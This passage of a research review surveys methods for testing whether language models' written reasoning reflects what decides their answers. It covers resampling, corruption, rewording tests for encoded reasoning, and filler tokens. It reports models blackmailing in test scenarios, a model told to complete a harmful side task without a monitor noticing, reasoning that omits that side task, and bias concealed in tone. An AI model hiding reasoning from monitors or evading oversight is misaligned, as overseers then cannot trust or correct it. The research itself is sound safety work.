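Du and colleagues also resample, but they prefer a simpler measure from reinforcement learning, the advantage, which is the probability of reaching the original final answer after the step minus the probability before it. In the invented example above, if the original answer was 19, the advantage is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. They object that the KL divergence does not show whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the divergence. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their filter leaves very few continuations to compare when the model nearly always writes the same sentence.

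Du and colleagues used 50 continuations per step and counted a step as consequential if it clearly changed the probability by more than 0.1. For Qwen3-1.7B, 1.8% of steps in their main test set met this standard with thinking mode off, and fewer did with it on. In correct traces from thinking mode, computation and uncertainty management were among the types of step most often consequential. This only partly agrees with the ranking in *Thought Anchors*, but the two studies also used different models, measures and ways of dividing the text.

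A step with an advantage of zero can still affect the answer. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly from whatever point it restarts. A step that works out part of the expression doesn't raise the model's chance of success, because the model would have done that work anyway. But if that step had contained a different value, the model might have reached a wrong answer.

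The same measure can show when something in the question has settled the answer in advance. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B accounts of personal disputes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. At least one step was consequential in 58% of its traces when the prompt didn't suggest an answer, but in only 15% when it did.

People or models would struggle to find these steps by reading a trace. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick them out from the text alone. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, beat chance but scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training models for the task helped considerably on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on traces that ended in a correct one.

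### Natural and unnatural replacements

Inserted text seems to have more effect when it is the model's own. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used scenarios in which reasoning models may blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. They inserted sentences meant to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other traces changed the outcome very little. They then had the model write many candidate sentences at the same point and inserted those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour.

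If this holds more widely, tests that insert handwritten mistakes may understate how much a model depends on its reasoning. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the model's own sentences also differed in wording from the handwritten ones and referred to what came before. But these differences may be what makes a replacement effective, and they are hard to reproduce by hand.

Resampling a sentence may not remove its idea from the reasoning, because the idea can return in a later sentence. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer returned, and counted the attempts. In the blackmail traces, statements about self-preservation were gone after about one to four attempts. Removing them completely hardly changed the model's decision, although a reader might well have taken them as the motive. Planning sentences had a larger effect.

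Some influences on a model's answer may be spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues took traces that a model had written after seeing a hint in its prompt, but that never mentioned the hint. They moved opening parts of these traces, of increasing length, to a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the parts got longer, usually without a sudden jump at any sentence. A method that scores one step at a time could rate every sentence in such a trace as unimportant, even though together they changed the answer.

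### Suppressing attention to a sentence

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through what the model writes afterwards. To find direct links between sentences, Bogdan and colleagues keep the trace fixed and block all attention to one sentence. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. They then measure how much the predicted probabilities of the tokens in each later sentence change.

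In the base-16 trace, this linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 (sentence 12) to the discovery of the conflict with 19 (sentence 43) and to the explanation of the error (sentence 66). These links match what the text appears to describe, which gives some reason to trust them.

Over all pairs of sentences, however, the results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, averaging 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, given that the resampling estimates are noisy and that blocking attention measures direct effects while resampling measures total effects. They also acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in conditions that did not occur in training, which is the kind of problem that resampling avoids.

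### Swapping in text from another problem

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the model's activations to choose which steps to damage. After each step, they converted the activations into word probabilities and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They looked for what they call confabulated steps, where this probability disagreed with what the trace had stated so far and was barely changing. This happens, for example, when the model seems to have settled on an answer but continues to deliberate in writing.

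In each of 1,733 traces, the researchers replaced one targeted step with the same number of tokens from another problem's trace, left the rest intact and forced a short answer. Accuracy fell by 0.002 (0.2 percentage points), compared with 0.020 when they replaced a nearby step and 0.021 when they replaced a random one. The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about made-up categories, where replacing the targeted step lowered accuracy by 0.088.

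The paper concludes that the model actively ignores the targeted steps. This is too strong, because the average combines opposite effects. On a task about keeping track of shuffled objects, the swap raised accuracy by 9.7 points, which would not have happened if the model had ignored the step. Swaps at other steps also lowered accuracy by only two points, so these models could usually do without any single step. The foreign text may also have been easy to disregard, as the Wikipedia paragraphs were for von Recum and colleagues' models. The result does show that replacing the steps identified using the internal signal did slightly less harm than replacing their neighbours.

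A second experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that this depends on the task. They cut reasoning traces either at a targeted step or one or two steps away from it, then forced an answer. On logical deduction problems, accuracy was 8 points higher when they cut at the targeted step than when they cut nearby. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, the location of the cut made no real difference.

### Corrupting steps by position

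In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a step's influence depends on its place in the trace. They corrupted one step, removed everything after it and measured the margin, m, by which the model favoured the correct answer. The margin is the difference between the raw scores of the correct token and its strongest competitor. Their measure is the percentage by which the margin shrinks:

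score = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|

A fall in the margin from 4 to 1 gives a score of 75, and a negative score means that corruption increased the margin. The researchers first divide both margins by a constant for each model, to compare models with different ranges of raw scores. But the constant cancels out of the formula, so it doesn't affect the score.

Ye and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, PrOntoQA and a bracket-matching task, using 100 examples of each. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both scored above 96. On PrOntoQA, DeepSeek-Coder scored 84 and Llama 21, while Gemma-2-9B scored −52 despite answering 99% of the questions correctly. They call Gemma's reasoning on PrOntoQA "anti-faithful". However, they removed the rest of the reasoning as well as corrupting a step, so Gemma may have become more confident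 simply because less of its reasoning remained.

The paper's main claim is that influence peaks 70–85% of the way through a trace and then decays, so that the last 15–30% could be cut. But only three of the nine model-task pairings peak within that range, based on the step counts the paper reports. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on PrOntoQA, influence peaks at the last of 16 steps, so no decay follows. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that a low score at a late step may only mean that the earlier steps were already enough.

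They also analyzed the models' hidden states, the internal activations at each token. They calculated how similar the hidden states for different examples were to one another, first with the clean traces and then with the corrupted ones, and compared the two patterns. The agreement between the patterns stayed about the same after the peak, which they take as a sign that the models keep tracking the problem internally without using the result. But the agreement was highest on GSM8K, at 0.55–0.57, where corruption also did the most harm to Llama's and DeepSeek-Coder's answers. Similar internal patterns are therefore poor evidence that a model is ignoring its reasoning.

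### What each method asks of a step

| Method | Treatment of the step | Question | Why a step the model used may score low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removed, with other steps kept | Is the remaining text enough? | Another step contains the same information |
| Perturbation | Kept, with details such as numbers changed | Does the answer follow these details? | The model finds the correct details elsewhere or cannot use the step yet |
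| Replacement | Exchanged for unrelated text | Does the model need anything in this step? | Another step contains the same information, and the new text is easy to disregard |
| Resampling | Compared with what the model might have written instead | Did this step change where the reasoning was going? | The model would have done the same work anyway |

Only one of these four methods would probably show that the multiplication in the third sentence of the television trace produced the answer. Deleting or replacing it would leave the answer at D, because the fourth sentence names D. Resampling from just before it would usually give D as well, since the model already has both figures and would multiply them again. But if the researchers changed 7.2% to 5.2% and forced an answer before the fourth sentence, the model would probably choose 4.67%, the closest option.

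## Rewording the reasoning

A rewording test checks for encoded reasoning by changing the wording of the reasoning while keeping its meaning. Anthropic gives an example in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the document it published on the model's tests and risks. A model might store information by choosing a bulleted list over a numbered one, then use that choice later in its reasoning. A reader would see nothing unusual in either list. Rewriting either list as plain sentences would remove the signal, and accuracy should fall if the model needed it.

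### Rewording the start of a short trace

Lanham and colleagues reworded only the opening of each trace, because the end usually states the answer, and let the main model write the rest. Accuracy stayed close to the original for almost every task and number of reworded sentences. This is evidence that a code hidden in the wording does not account for most of the benefit of reasoning, but it comes mainly from one task, AQuA. If such a code produced the benefit, rewording should push accuracy back towards its level without a trace, which on AQuA was 15 points lower. On the other seven tasks, the trace had changed accuracy by less than five points, so removing a code would have had little effect on it. Comparing individual answers would have been more sensitive on a task such as LogiQA, where reasoning changed many answers but hardly affected accuracy.

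The main model could also have encoded information in the sentences it wrote after the reworded opening. For instance, if the researchers reworded the first two sentences of the television trace, the model would still write the multiplication in its own words.

Rewording can also change the meaning slightly. One original trace in the paper included the claims that sound waves travel through matter and that the only similarity between light and sound is that both are waves. After rewording, the claims were that sound waves *require* matter and that light and sound are both waves but differ in many fundamental ways. Changes like these could raise or lower accuracy even if the original contained no code.

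### Training a model on reworded traces

Encoded reasoning seems more likely in reasoning models than in the assistant Lanham and colleagues tested, because reasoning models have had far more of the kind of reinforcement learning that can reward any text leading to a right answer. In 2025, Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for encoded reasoning in an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the company's reasoning models.

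One option was to reword each paragraph as the model wrote it. But in an exploratory trial, asking the model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, even without any rewording. A fall in accuracy under this method could therefore have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the rewording.

Roger used distillation instead. He had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword about 10,000 correct traces on maths problems. He then trained one copy of the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to imitate the original traces and another to imitate the reworded ones. Each copy solved MATH problems by writing its own traces. If the original wording held information that the model needed, the copy trained on reworded traces should have done worse, but the two scored almost the same.

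A rewording model might replace one code with another. For example, if it turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and every bulleted list into a numbered one, the choice of list style would carry the same information as before. To make this less likely, Roger told the model to follow a standard style and sampled its output with some randomness. Accuracy was slightly lower when he had it reword the traces in separate pieces, which made the style less consistent. But the two results are not strictly comparable, because only the main test left out the roughly 10% of traces whose length changed by more than a quarter.

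Roger also estimated an upper limit on what encoded reasoning could contribute. From reading the reworded traces, he thought rewording had broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and content. If breaking a fifth of that link lowers accuracy by *g* points, breaking all of it would lower accuracy by 5*g*. This gave a limit of about 7 points, which implies that the two models differed by about 1.4. Reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Roger said he would be very concerned if a future model showed a difference of about 5 points, which would raise the limit to 25.

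The estimate assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the damage. A code that repeated each piece of information several times might lose a fifth of its signals without lowering accuracy, and the true contribution could then be well above 7 points. Roger calls the argument a rough sketch. He also notes that a small amount of readable reasoning might account for most of the 50 points, in which case more of the reasoning could be hidden.

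The test also measures newly trained models, not the one that wrote the traces. It shows that the readable content is enough to teach a model to solve these problems, but the original model could still have used a code that it did not need for accuracy, perhaps to save space. Roger's traces came from runs with a generous length limit, though, so there was little pressure to save space. Models trained to keep their reasoning short would be a harder test.

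### Later Claude models

Anthropic has since repeated the test on two newer models, the second in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model that wrote the traces | Traces | Rewording model | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early version) | about 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own maths problems |

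In both repeats, the model trained on reworded traces did about as well as the one trained on the originals. Anthropic concludes that most of the information these models use from their traces on maths tasks is probably understandable to people. The later results are more convincing because the newer rewording model copied large chunks of the original less often than Roger's did. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a difference of a few points would be hard to detect. Both repeats used traces from before the end of training, but Anthropic argues that this matters little because most of the reinforcement learning was complete and a code would probably emerge gradually.

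All three tests used maths problems, where a model has little reason to hide anything. Anthropic warns that Mythos Preview may leave relevant information out of its reasoning even if it uses no code. Rewording cannot recover this missing information. In one set of tests, Anthropic told the model to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the model had a large reasoning budget, its written reasoning focused on the main task and did not explicitly mention the side task.

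Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) write in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have published a test for encoded reasoning. Three of Anthropic's later *System Cards* (all 2026) list no section on such a test: those for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A new test would be useful because Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Anthropic also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning.

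### Rewording long traces partway through

Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any other intervention they tested, though accuracy stayed high. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, to reword each trace up to the point of interruption. They compared 100 reworded traces with the originals by hand to check that the content was the same.

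The reworded text also expressed much less doubt. Doubt appeared in about 7% of its sentences and 8% of the sentences the models wrote next, compared with the usual 15%. On the problem about the two-digit number, the model had written that "maybe there's a simpler way" than splitting the number into digits, and ended with "Let me see". In the reworded version, this open question became a decision that, for simplicity, "we can directly use *N*".

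Von Recum and colleagues argue that the models continued in this more confident style, checked themselves less and stopped too soon. Their length figures partly support this. Averaged over the five interruption points, traces became 22–62% shorter in seven of the nine models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote 331% more, but it wrote even more after every other intervention. Llama-Nemotron-8B was the clearer exception, writing 238% more.

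However, the researchers did not count inserted text in these lengths. If they excluded the whole reworded opening, which covered half of the trace on average, traces would look about 50% shorter even if the models had continued exactly as before. The result from rewording only the first tenth is better evidence. Traces became about 60% shorter in four of five models, and excluding the opening could explain little of that.

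A loss of doubt would explain both the shorter traces and the lower accuracy. The loss of a code would explain the lower accuracy, but not obviously the shorter traces. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after the reworded text raised majority robustness by 3 points when the interruption came a tenth of the way through, and by 0.2 points at nine-tenths. A single word could not restore a lost code, but it might prompt the model to check its work. This is weak evidence for a loss of doubt, because "Wait" helped about as much after an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph.

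One of Roger's traces is also consistent with the doubt explanation. The model correctly calculated that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then wrote "Actually, hang on" and checked the calculation. The rewording model replaced this phrase with "This is wrong", which was false, but kept the check. If Roger's reworded traces generally kept such checks, that could be why training on them did so little harm. This comparison is loose because Roger's models were trained on reworded text, while von Recum and colleagues' models had to continue from it.

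Unfamiliar style could also have lowered accuracy, since the models were continuing a text that no longer read like their own. A correct step written by another model did little harm, but that was only one step, not the whole opening. Researchers could separate these explanations by removing only the expressions of doubt in one condition, and keeping them but rewording everything else in another. If doubt matters, and the other explanations don't, accuracy should fall only in the first condition. Rewording could still lower accuracy in the second by disrupting a code or making the style unfamiliar.

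The doubt explanation seems the most likely of the three. If it is right, the rewrite lost part of the meaning, and the result is not evidence of encoded reasoning, because a reader can see expressions of doubt and understand what they do.

### Information that survives rewording

Anwar and colleagues argue that both outcomes of Anthropic's distillation test are hard to interpret. Accuracy might fall because the rewording model dropped a legitimate step, or because its style is harder to learn. Accuracy might not fall even if the original traces contain a code, either because the code survived rewording or because the model trained on the original traces failed to learn it and so scored the same as the model trained on the reworded ones.

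Some codes survive rewording because they look like part of the content. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track coin flips, writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A rewording model that did not know the code might well keep these words because they appear to be the subject of the text. A model could also encode information in the order of its ideas or its choice of examples, and a good rewrite would keep both.

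Anwar and colleagues propose a test that does not need rewording. They give the same trace to the model that wrote it and to a trusted model of similar ability, and have both answer immediately. They then compare how much the trace helps each one:

gap = 1 − (gain for the trusted model) / (gain for the original model)

In the coin experiment, the trace raised the original model's accuracy by 52 points. It raised the other model's accuracy by only about 4 points when that model had learned no code words, which gave a gap of 0.92. A weaker outside model can distort the result. A smaller model with lower accuracy of its own sometimes gained more from a readable trace than the original model did, which made the gap negative. Zhai and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o-mini has a similar problem.

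The coin model used a code because the researchers trained it to. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) found that models learn to hide a message in ordinary text, or to reason in an openly unreadable code, more easily than they learn to hide their reasoning in innocent-looking text. This makes fully hidden reasoning less likely in current models, but a trace can mislead its reader even without hidden reasoning.

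In another experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a model summarized loan applications and then decided each one from its summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The researchers rewarded the model for writing negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and penalized it for mentioning nationality. Its decisions matched the data about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a rule based on income and expenses. A good rewrite of the summary would keep its tone, so the decisions would probably stay the same. Anwar and colleagues' own measure showed no gap either, because the outside model could use the tone just as well. A reader who took the summary at face value would not learn from either test that nationality had decided the outcome.

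## Replacing the reasoning with filler tokens

Replacing a reasoning trace with filler tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 100, removes its meaning, which rewording preserves. If a model does better with filler than when it answers immediately, it has benefited from text that contains no reasoning. The usual explanation is that the extra tokens allow more computation.

### Width without depth

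A language model passes every token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer produces an internal state that the model can use at later tokens through attention. This also happens for filler tokens such as dots. The model can therefore work on different parts of a problem in parallel across a row of dots, then combine the results when it produces the answer.

However, dots do not let the model carry out a longer chain of steps. At each layer, a token's computation can use only what the layer below has produced, so no other column can use a result that first appears in the last layer. The model can pass that result on by writing it down, but not by writing a dot. Once the model has written "7.2%" in the television trace, that figure enters the next column at the first layer and can go through all the layers again. The essay *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares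 filler to making a model's layers larger, and written reasoning to adding more layers.

London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that models with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve strictly more problems with filler than without it, if the amount of filler can grow with the length of the input. In their construction, each filler token stands for a gate in a logic circuit or for a wire between two gates. One layer of the model copies values to the wires and the next computes the gates, so the model needs two layers to compute each layer of the circuit. More filler allows a wider circuit, but a deeper circuit needs more layers. By contrast, earlier work that they cite shows that a model that writes enough intermediate steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in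 polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length). These proofs show what such models could compute with the right weights, but not whether training would produce those weights.

The distinction is also less sharp in practice than in theory, because a model can sometimes do sequential work in parallel. If a calculation depends on a number x that the model hasn't found yet, the model could do the calculation for every likely value of x at once, then keep the result for the correct value. Spreading a difficult step over several columns might also let the model finish it in fewer layers, leaving more layers for the next step. So if filler tokens help with a problem that people solve step by step, that doesn't contradict the limit on depth.

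### The early negative results

Filler did not help the model that Lanham and colleagues tested. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy fell slightly as the filler got longer, which they suggest may be because the model had not seen such text in training. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites a similar result from experiments that Sachan ran in 2023 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In those experiments, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better with filler than without it. GPT-4 gained about 10 points on GSM8K but showed no clear benefit on three other maths tasks.

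These results could mean that models of this kind cannot use filler, that these particular models had not learned to, or that the tasks did not suit it. Pfau and colleagues therefore designed a task well suited to filler. The model is given a list of short strings of digits and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For the strings 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero. Because no pair's sum depends on another's, a model can solve this with dots by adding one pair of strings at each dot, then checking whether a third string completes any of the pairs.

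They trained a small model from scratch, with four layers and 34 million parameters. On lists of six strings, it learned the task with or without dots. On lists of 12, it got every answer right with dots. A model trained to answer immediately scored 66%, close to guessing, even though it made five times as many passes through its training data. In a second task, the model had to match pairs in a list after undoing a scrambling rule given only at the end. Accuracy was 94% with dots, 95% with written working and 79% with neither.

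The models learned this only from very specific training data. Half of the examples contained dots, and the other half contained all the pair sums written out, which showed the model a method it could run in parallel. When every example contained dots, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than when the model answered at once. Pfau and colleagues also tried written working in which later steps depended on earlier results, as is usual in human working. In eight of nine runs, the model did not learn to use the dots. They concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that nothing in the models' design ruled it out.

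### Gains in later models

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found that several newer models benefit from filler when given only ten worked examples in the prompt. He used 907 mostly easy competition maths problems and made each model answer immediately with a number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem in the prompt. Dots and the dummy text "lorem ipsum" worked about as well as counting.

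Stating the problem five times instead of once also raised accuracy to 51%. A model processes the start of a problem before the end, so a second copy, unlike dots, lets it process the opening words again with the whole question in context. This may be why weaker models gained more from repetition than from filler. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the two gains were nearly the same.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model in which Greenblatt could measure a benefit, so the effect existed before anyone reported it. The results from older models still hold. On generated arithmetic problems such as nested sums and products, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing from counting, while Opus 4.5 rose from 47% to 59%. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 did no better counting to 3,000 than counting to 300.

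These gains are small compared with those from written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 91% of the competition problems when it could reason in up to 12,000 tokens, so filler closed only about an eighth of the gap between answering immediately and reasoning. The problems were also easy by the standards of such models, and Opus 4.5 could solve nearly half of them without written reasoning.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports a similar test on thirteen models, with gains of up to 13 points across settings. The table shows accuracy with and without a count from 1 to 100 for the ten models that the researchers could reliably stop from reasoning in words.

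| Model | Arithmetic (%), without / with filler | Four-digit multiplication (%), without / with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 / 57.0 | 71.8 / 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 / 61.7 | 96.0 / 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 / 40.2 | 61.0 / 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 / 32.7 | 70.6 / 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 / 22.8 | 92.0 / 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 / 16.0 | 99.3 / 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 / 14.1 | 77.0 / 82.7 |
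| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 / 12.6 | 31.5 / 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 / 13.4 | 42.2 / 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 / 9.7 | 69.6 / 69.2 |

Only three models gained clearly from filler on arithmetic. General ability at the task does not explain which models gained, because DeepSeek V3.2 started slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gained, yet did not improve itself. On multiplication, several open models gained too. A model's failure to gain on a single test with one kind of filler is therefore poor evidence that it cannot use filler at all.

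The largest gain in the study, Claude Opus 4.6's apparent rise from 62% to 92% on arithmetic, should be set aside. Baherwani and colleagues could not write the beginning of its answer, and in about 90% of cases where they asked it to count, it wrote out some reasoning anyway. They discarded those cases, which probably left the easier problems. With Opus 4.5, they could measure how much this matters. It scored 67% on the problems that remained after discarding, but only 57–58% when they began each answer with "Answer:", which almost eliminated written reasoning.

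Two of their controls support the idea that the model works on the question while it processes the filler. The model can use only earlier tokens when it processes each one, so filler placed before the question should not help. For Opus 4.5 on multiplication, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised accuracy by 9 points, compared with less than 2 when the repeated words came before it. Leaving out the instruction that mentioned the filler made no difference, so the gain was not simply a response to a hint to think harder.

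In one setting without worked examples, however, filler tokens still improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the researchers blocked those tokens from attending to any earlier text, including the question. The model could not have used them to work on the question, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. A gain in accuracy from filler is therefore not enough to show hidden reasoning.

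### Chains of facts

If filler adds no depth, it should help less as a problem needs more steps in sequence. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. To answer without writing anything first, the model must recall the age and then look up the element within one pass through its layers.

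| Model | Two facts (%), without / with filler | Three facts (%), without / with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 / 60 | 18 / 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 / 31 | 5 / 7 |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. Another of Greenblatt's experiments suggests a cause other than the expected limit on depth. He put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow entries from one table to the next. With the problem and tables repeated, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two- and three-step question and more than 75% of the four-step ones. It evidently had enough layers for four simple lookups. Recalling an obscure fact may take more layers than finding it in a table, or the model may recall it less reliably when it has only just worked out which fact it needs.

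The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less reliable than those for Claude. Google offers no way to switch off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of each answer for it and counted a response as wrong if it included any reasoning. This could make the model look worse than it is. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning the text, which would make it look better.

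### Moving internal states between problems

A more direct test of whether a model stores useful work at the filler tokens is to replace what it has stored there. As a model reads each token, it saves numbers at every layer and uses them when it processes later tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) copied only the numbers saved at the filler tokens from one problem into another, using two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

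They first checked that filler helped. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On short chains of equations, it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 improved by only 3 points on questions that involve adding two recalled facts. The reasoning model Kimi K2.5, with its reasoning switched off, also improved on the equations, from 31% to 46%, and it improved when it wrote the filler itself.

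For the transplant, the researchers paired questions that differed only in the fact. For example, one question might be about Mozart, who died at 35, making the correct answer 128, and the other about Schubert, who died at 31, making it 124. The researchers let the model read the Mozart question and its 100 dots, then replaced the states at those dots with the ones saved from the Schubert question. The prompt is still about Mozart, so the model should still answer 128 if it takes nothing from the dots. If it takes the composer's age from them, its answer should move towards 124.

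DeepSeek V3 shifted toward the other question's answer but usually did not give it. Across 500 pairs, that answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, but the model gave it only 13% of the time. On the equations, the other problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place. The model changed its answer in 35% of the 409 pairs but switched to the other problem's answer in only 6%, so most of the changes were to a third answer.

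These results are good evidence that the dots hold information about the particular problem and that the model uses it. Partial success is unsurprising, because the model can still read the original question, which points to the original answer. It is less clear what information the dots hold. The model might have worked out Schubert's age there, or it might only have copied "Schubert" from the question and worked out his age later.

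An experiment with two facts favours the first possibility. Brauer and colleagues found the dots where they could read the first of the two numbers from the model's internal states. Transplanting only those 12 positions moved the other answer up by 65 places, compared with 70 places for all the positions and 12 places for the remaining 41. If the model had merely copied the question across the dots, there would be no obvious reason for the effect to be concentrated at the dots where the number could be read.

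The readings are also consistent with parallel work. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order of layers as when the model answered without filler. With written reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. This suggests that the model was spreading its usual single pass over more columns rather than producing a silent chain of thought, though Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task.

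### From filler to ordinary traces

A model that can do hidden computation while producing dots could presumably also do it while producing words. An overseer might then read a sensible trace that leaves out some of the computation that decided the answer. But an improvement from filler tokens does not show that this happens in ordinary traces. In the filler experiments the model cannot write anything useful, whereas a model that is free to reason can write down results and build on them. In an ordinary trace, the model also has to use the computation at each token to choose the next word.

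To find out whether a particular trace serves as filler, researchers have to replace that trace. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, swap it for reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task. A question about a pattern of binary digits might get a calculation about calendar dates. They compare p, the probability of the original answer after the original trace, with q, its probability after the irrelevant one:

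substantivity = (ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q)

A score near zero means that the irrelevant text did as well, and a score near 1 means that the content mattered a lot. The formula is very sensitive when the model is almost certain. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.97 scores 0.50, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.25 scores only 0.33. Scores from easy and hard questions are therefore difficult to compare. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by tracking how a model's scores change during training on the same kind of question.

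A low score can also mean either that the model used the trace only for extra computation or that it didn't need a trace at all. Liu and colleagues distinguish these cases with a second score, necessity, which they calculate from the probability of the answer with no trace. If the answer is likely after both the original trace and the filler but unlikely with no trace, extra computation is the better explanation. If it is equally likely in all three cases, the reasoning was probably post-hoc.

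A high score can also mislead, because strange text can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the missing reasoning. In an extreme case, Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B lists of animal names as filler, and its accuracy on multiplication fell from 91% to almost zero, largely because it wrote at length instead of giving short answers. In a test that replaced a trace with animal names, this drop would have looked like complete dependence on the trace.

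*Why2Speak* (2026) uses filler as a control. It studies a model that decides whether to intervene in a conversation, and finds that disrupting the format of the reasoning is enough to change some decisions. Counting every changed decision would therefore overstate how much the model depends on its reasoning. The paper instead compares partial reasoning with neutral filler, which disrupts the format but has no relevant content. The remaining difference was modest but statistically reliable. Researchers could use the same control when they delete or corrupt reasoning, but if the model benefits from filler, the control would raise accuracy and make the reasoning look less important than it was.

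## Model size, task difficulty and the role of accuracy

Cutting a model's trace changes few answers on questions that the model can already answer well. Lanham and colleagues likewise expected a larger model's trace to change fewer of its answers, because a larger model can answer more questions without reasoning. They tested this on a series of assistants with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on human feedback.

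Forcing an answer after every sentence for every model would have taken a lot of computation, so the comparison across models used only the answer given without chain of thought and the answer given after the full trace. The match rate is the share of questions on which these two answers agree, and a higher match rate means less dependence on the written reasoning. The justification for this shortcut was that the match rate predicts the early-answering and adding-mistakes results well, including how those tests rank the tasks. But those results all came from the largest model, so they don't show that the shortcut works equally well for smaller ones.

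Dependence on the written reasoning mostly rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model, and on most tasks dependence fell steadily between those two sizes. On six tasks, all except AQuA and LogiQA, the 13-billion-parameter model also changed its answer more often than any smaller model. The paper's summary, that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most tasks, therefore applies only from 13 billion parameters upward.

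Lanham and colleagues suspect that the smallest models cannot yet use reasoning, because it hardly improved their accuracy, and that the largest may be able to predict the answer confidently without it. They conclude that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task, so people who need faithful explanations might have to choose a less capable model. The accuracy figures loosely fit this explanation, since on four of the eight tasks the model that depended most on its reasoning also gained the most accuracy from it.

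### Adding up numbers

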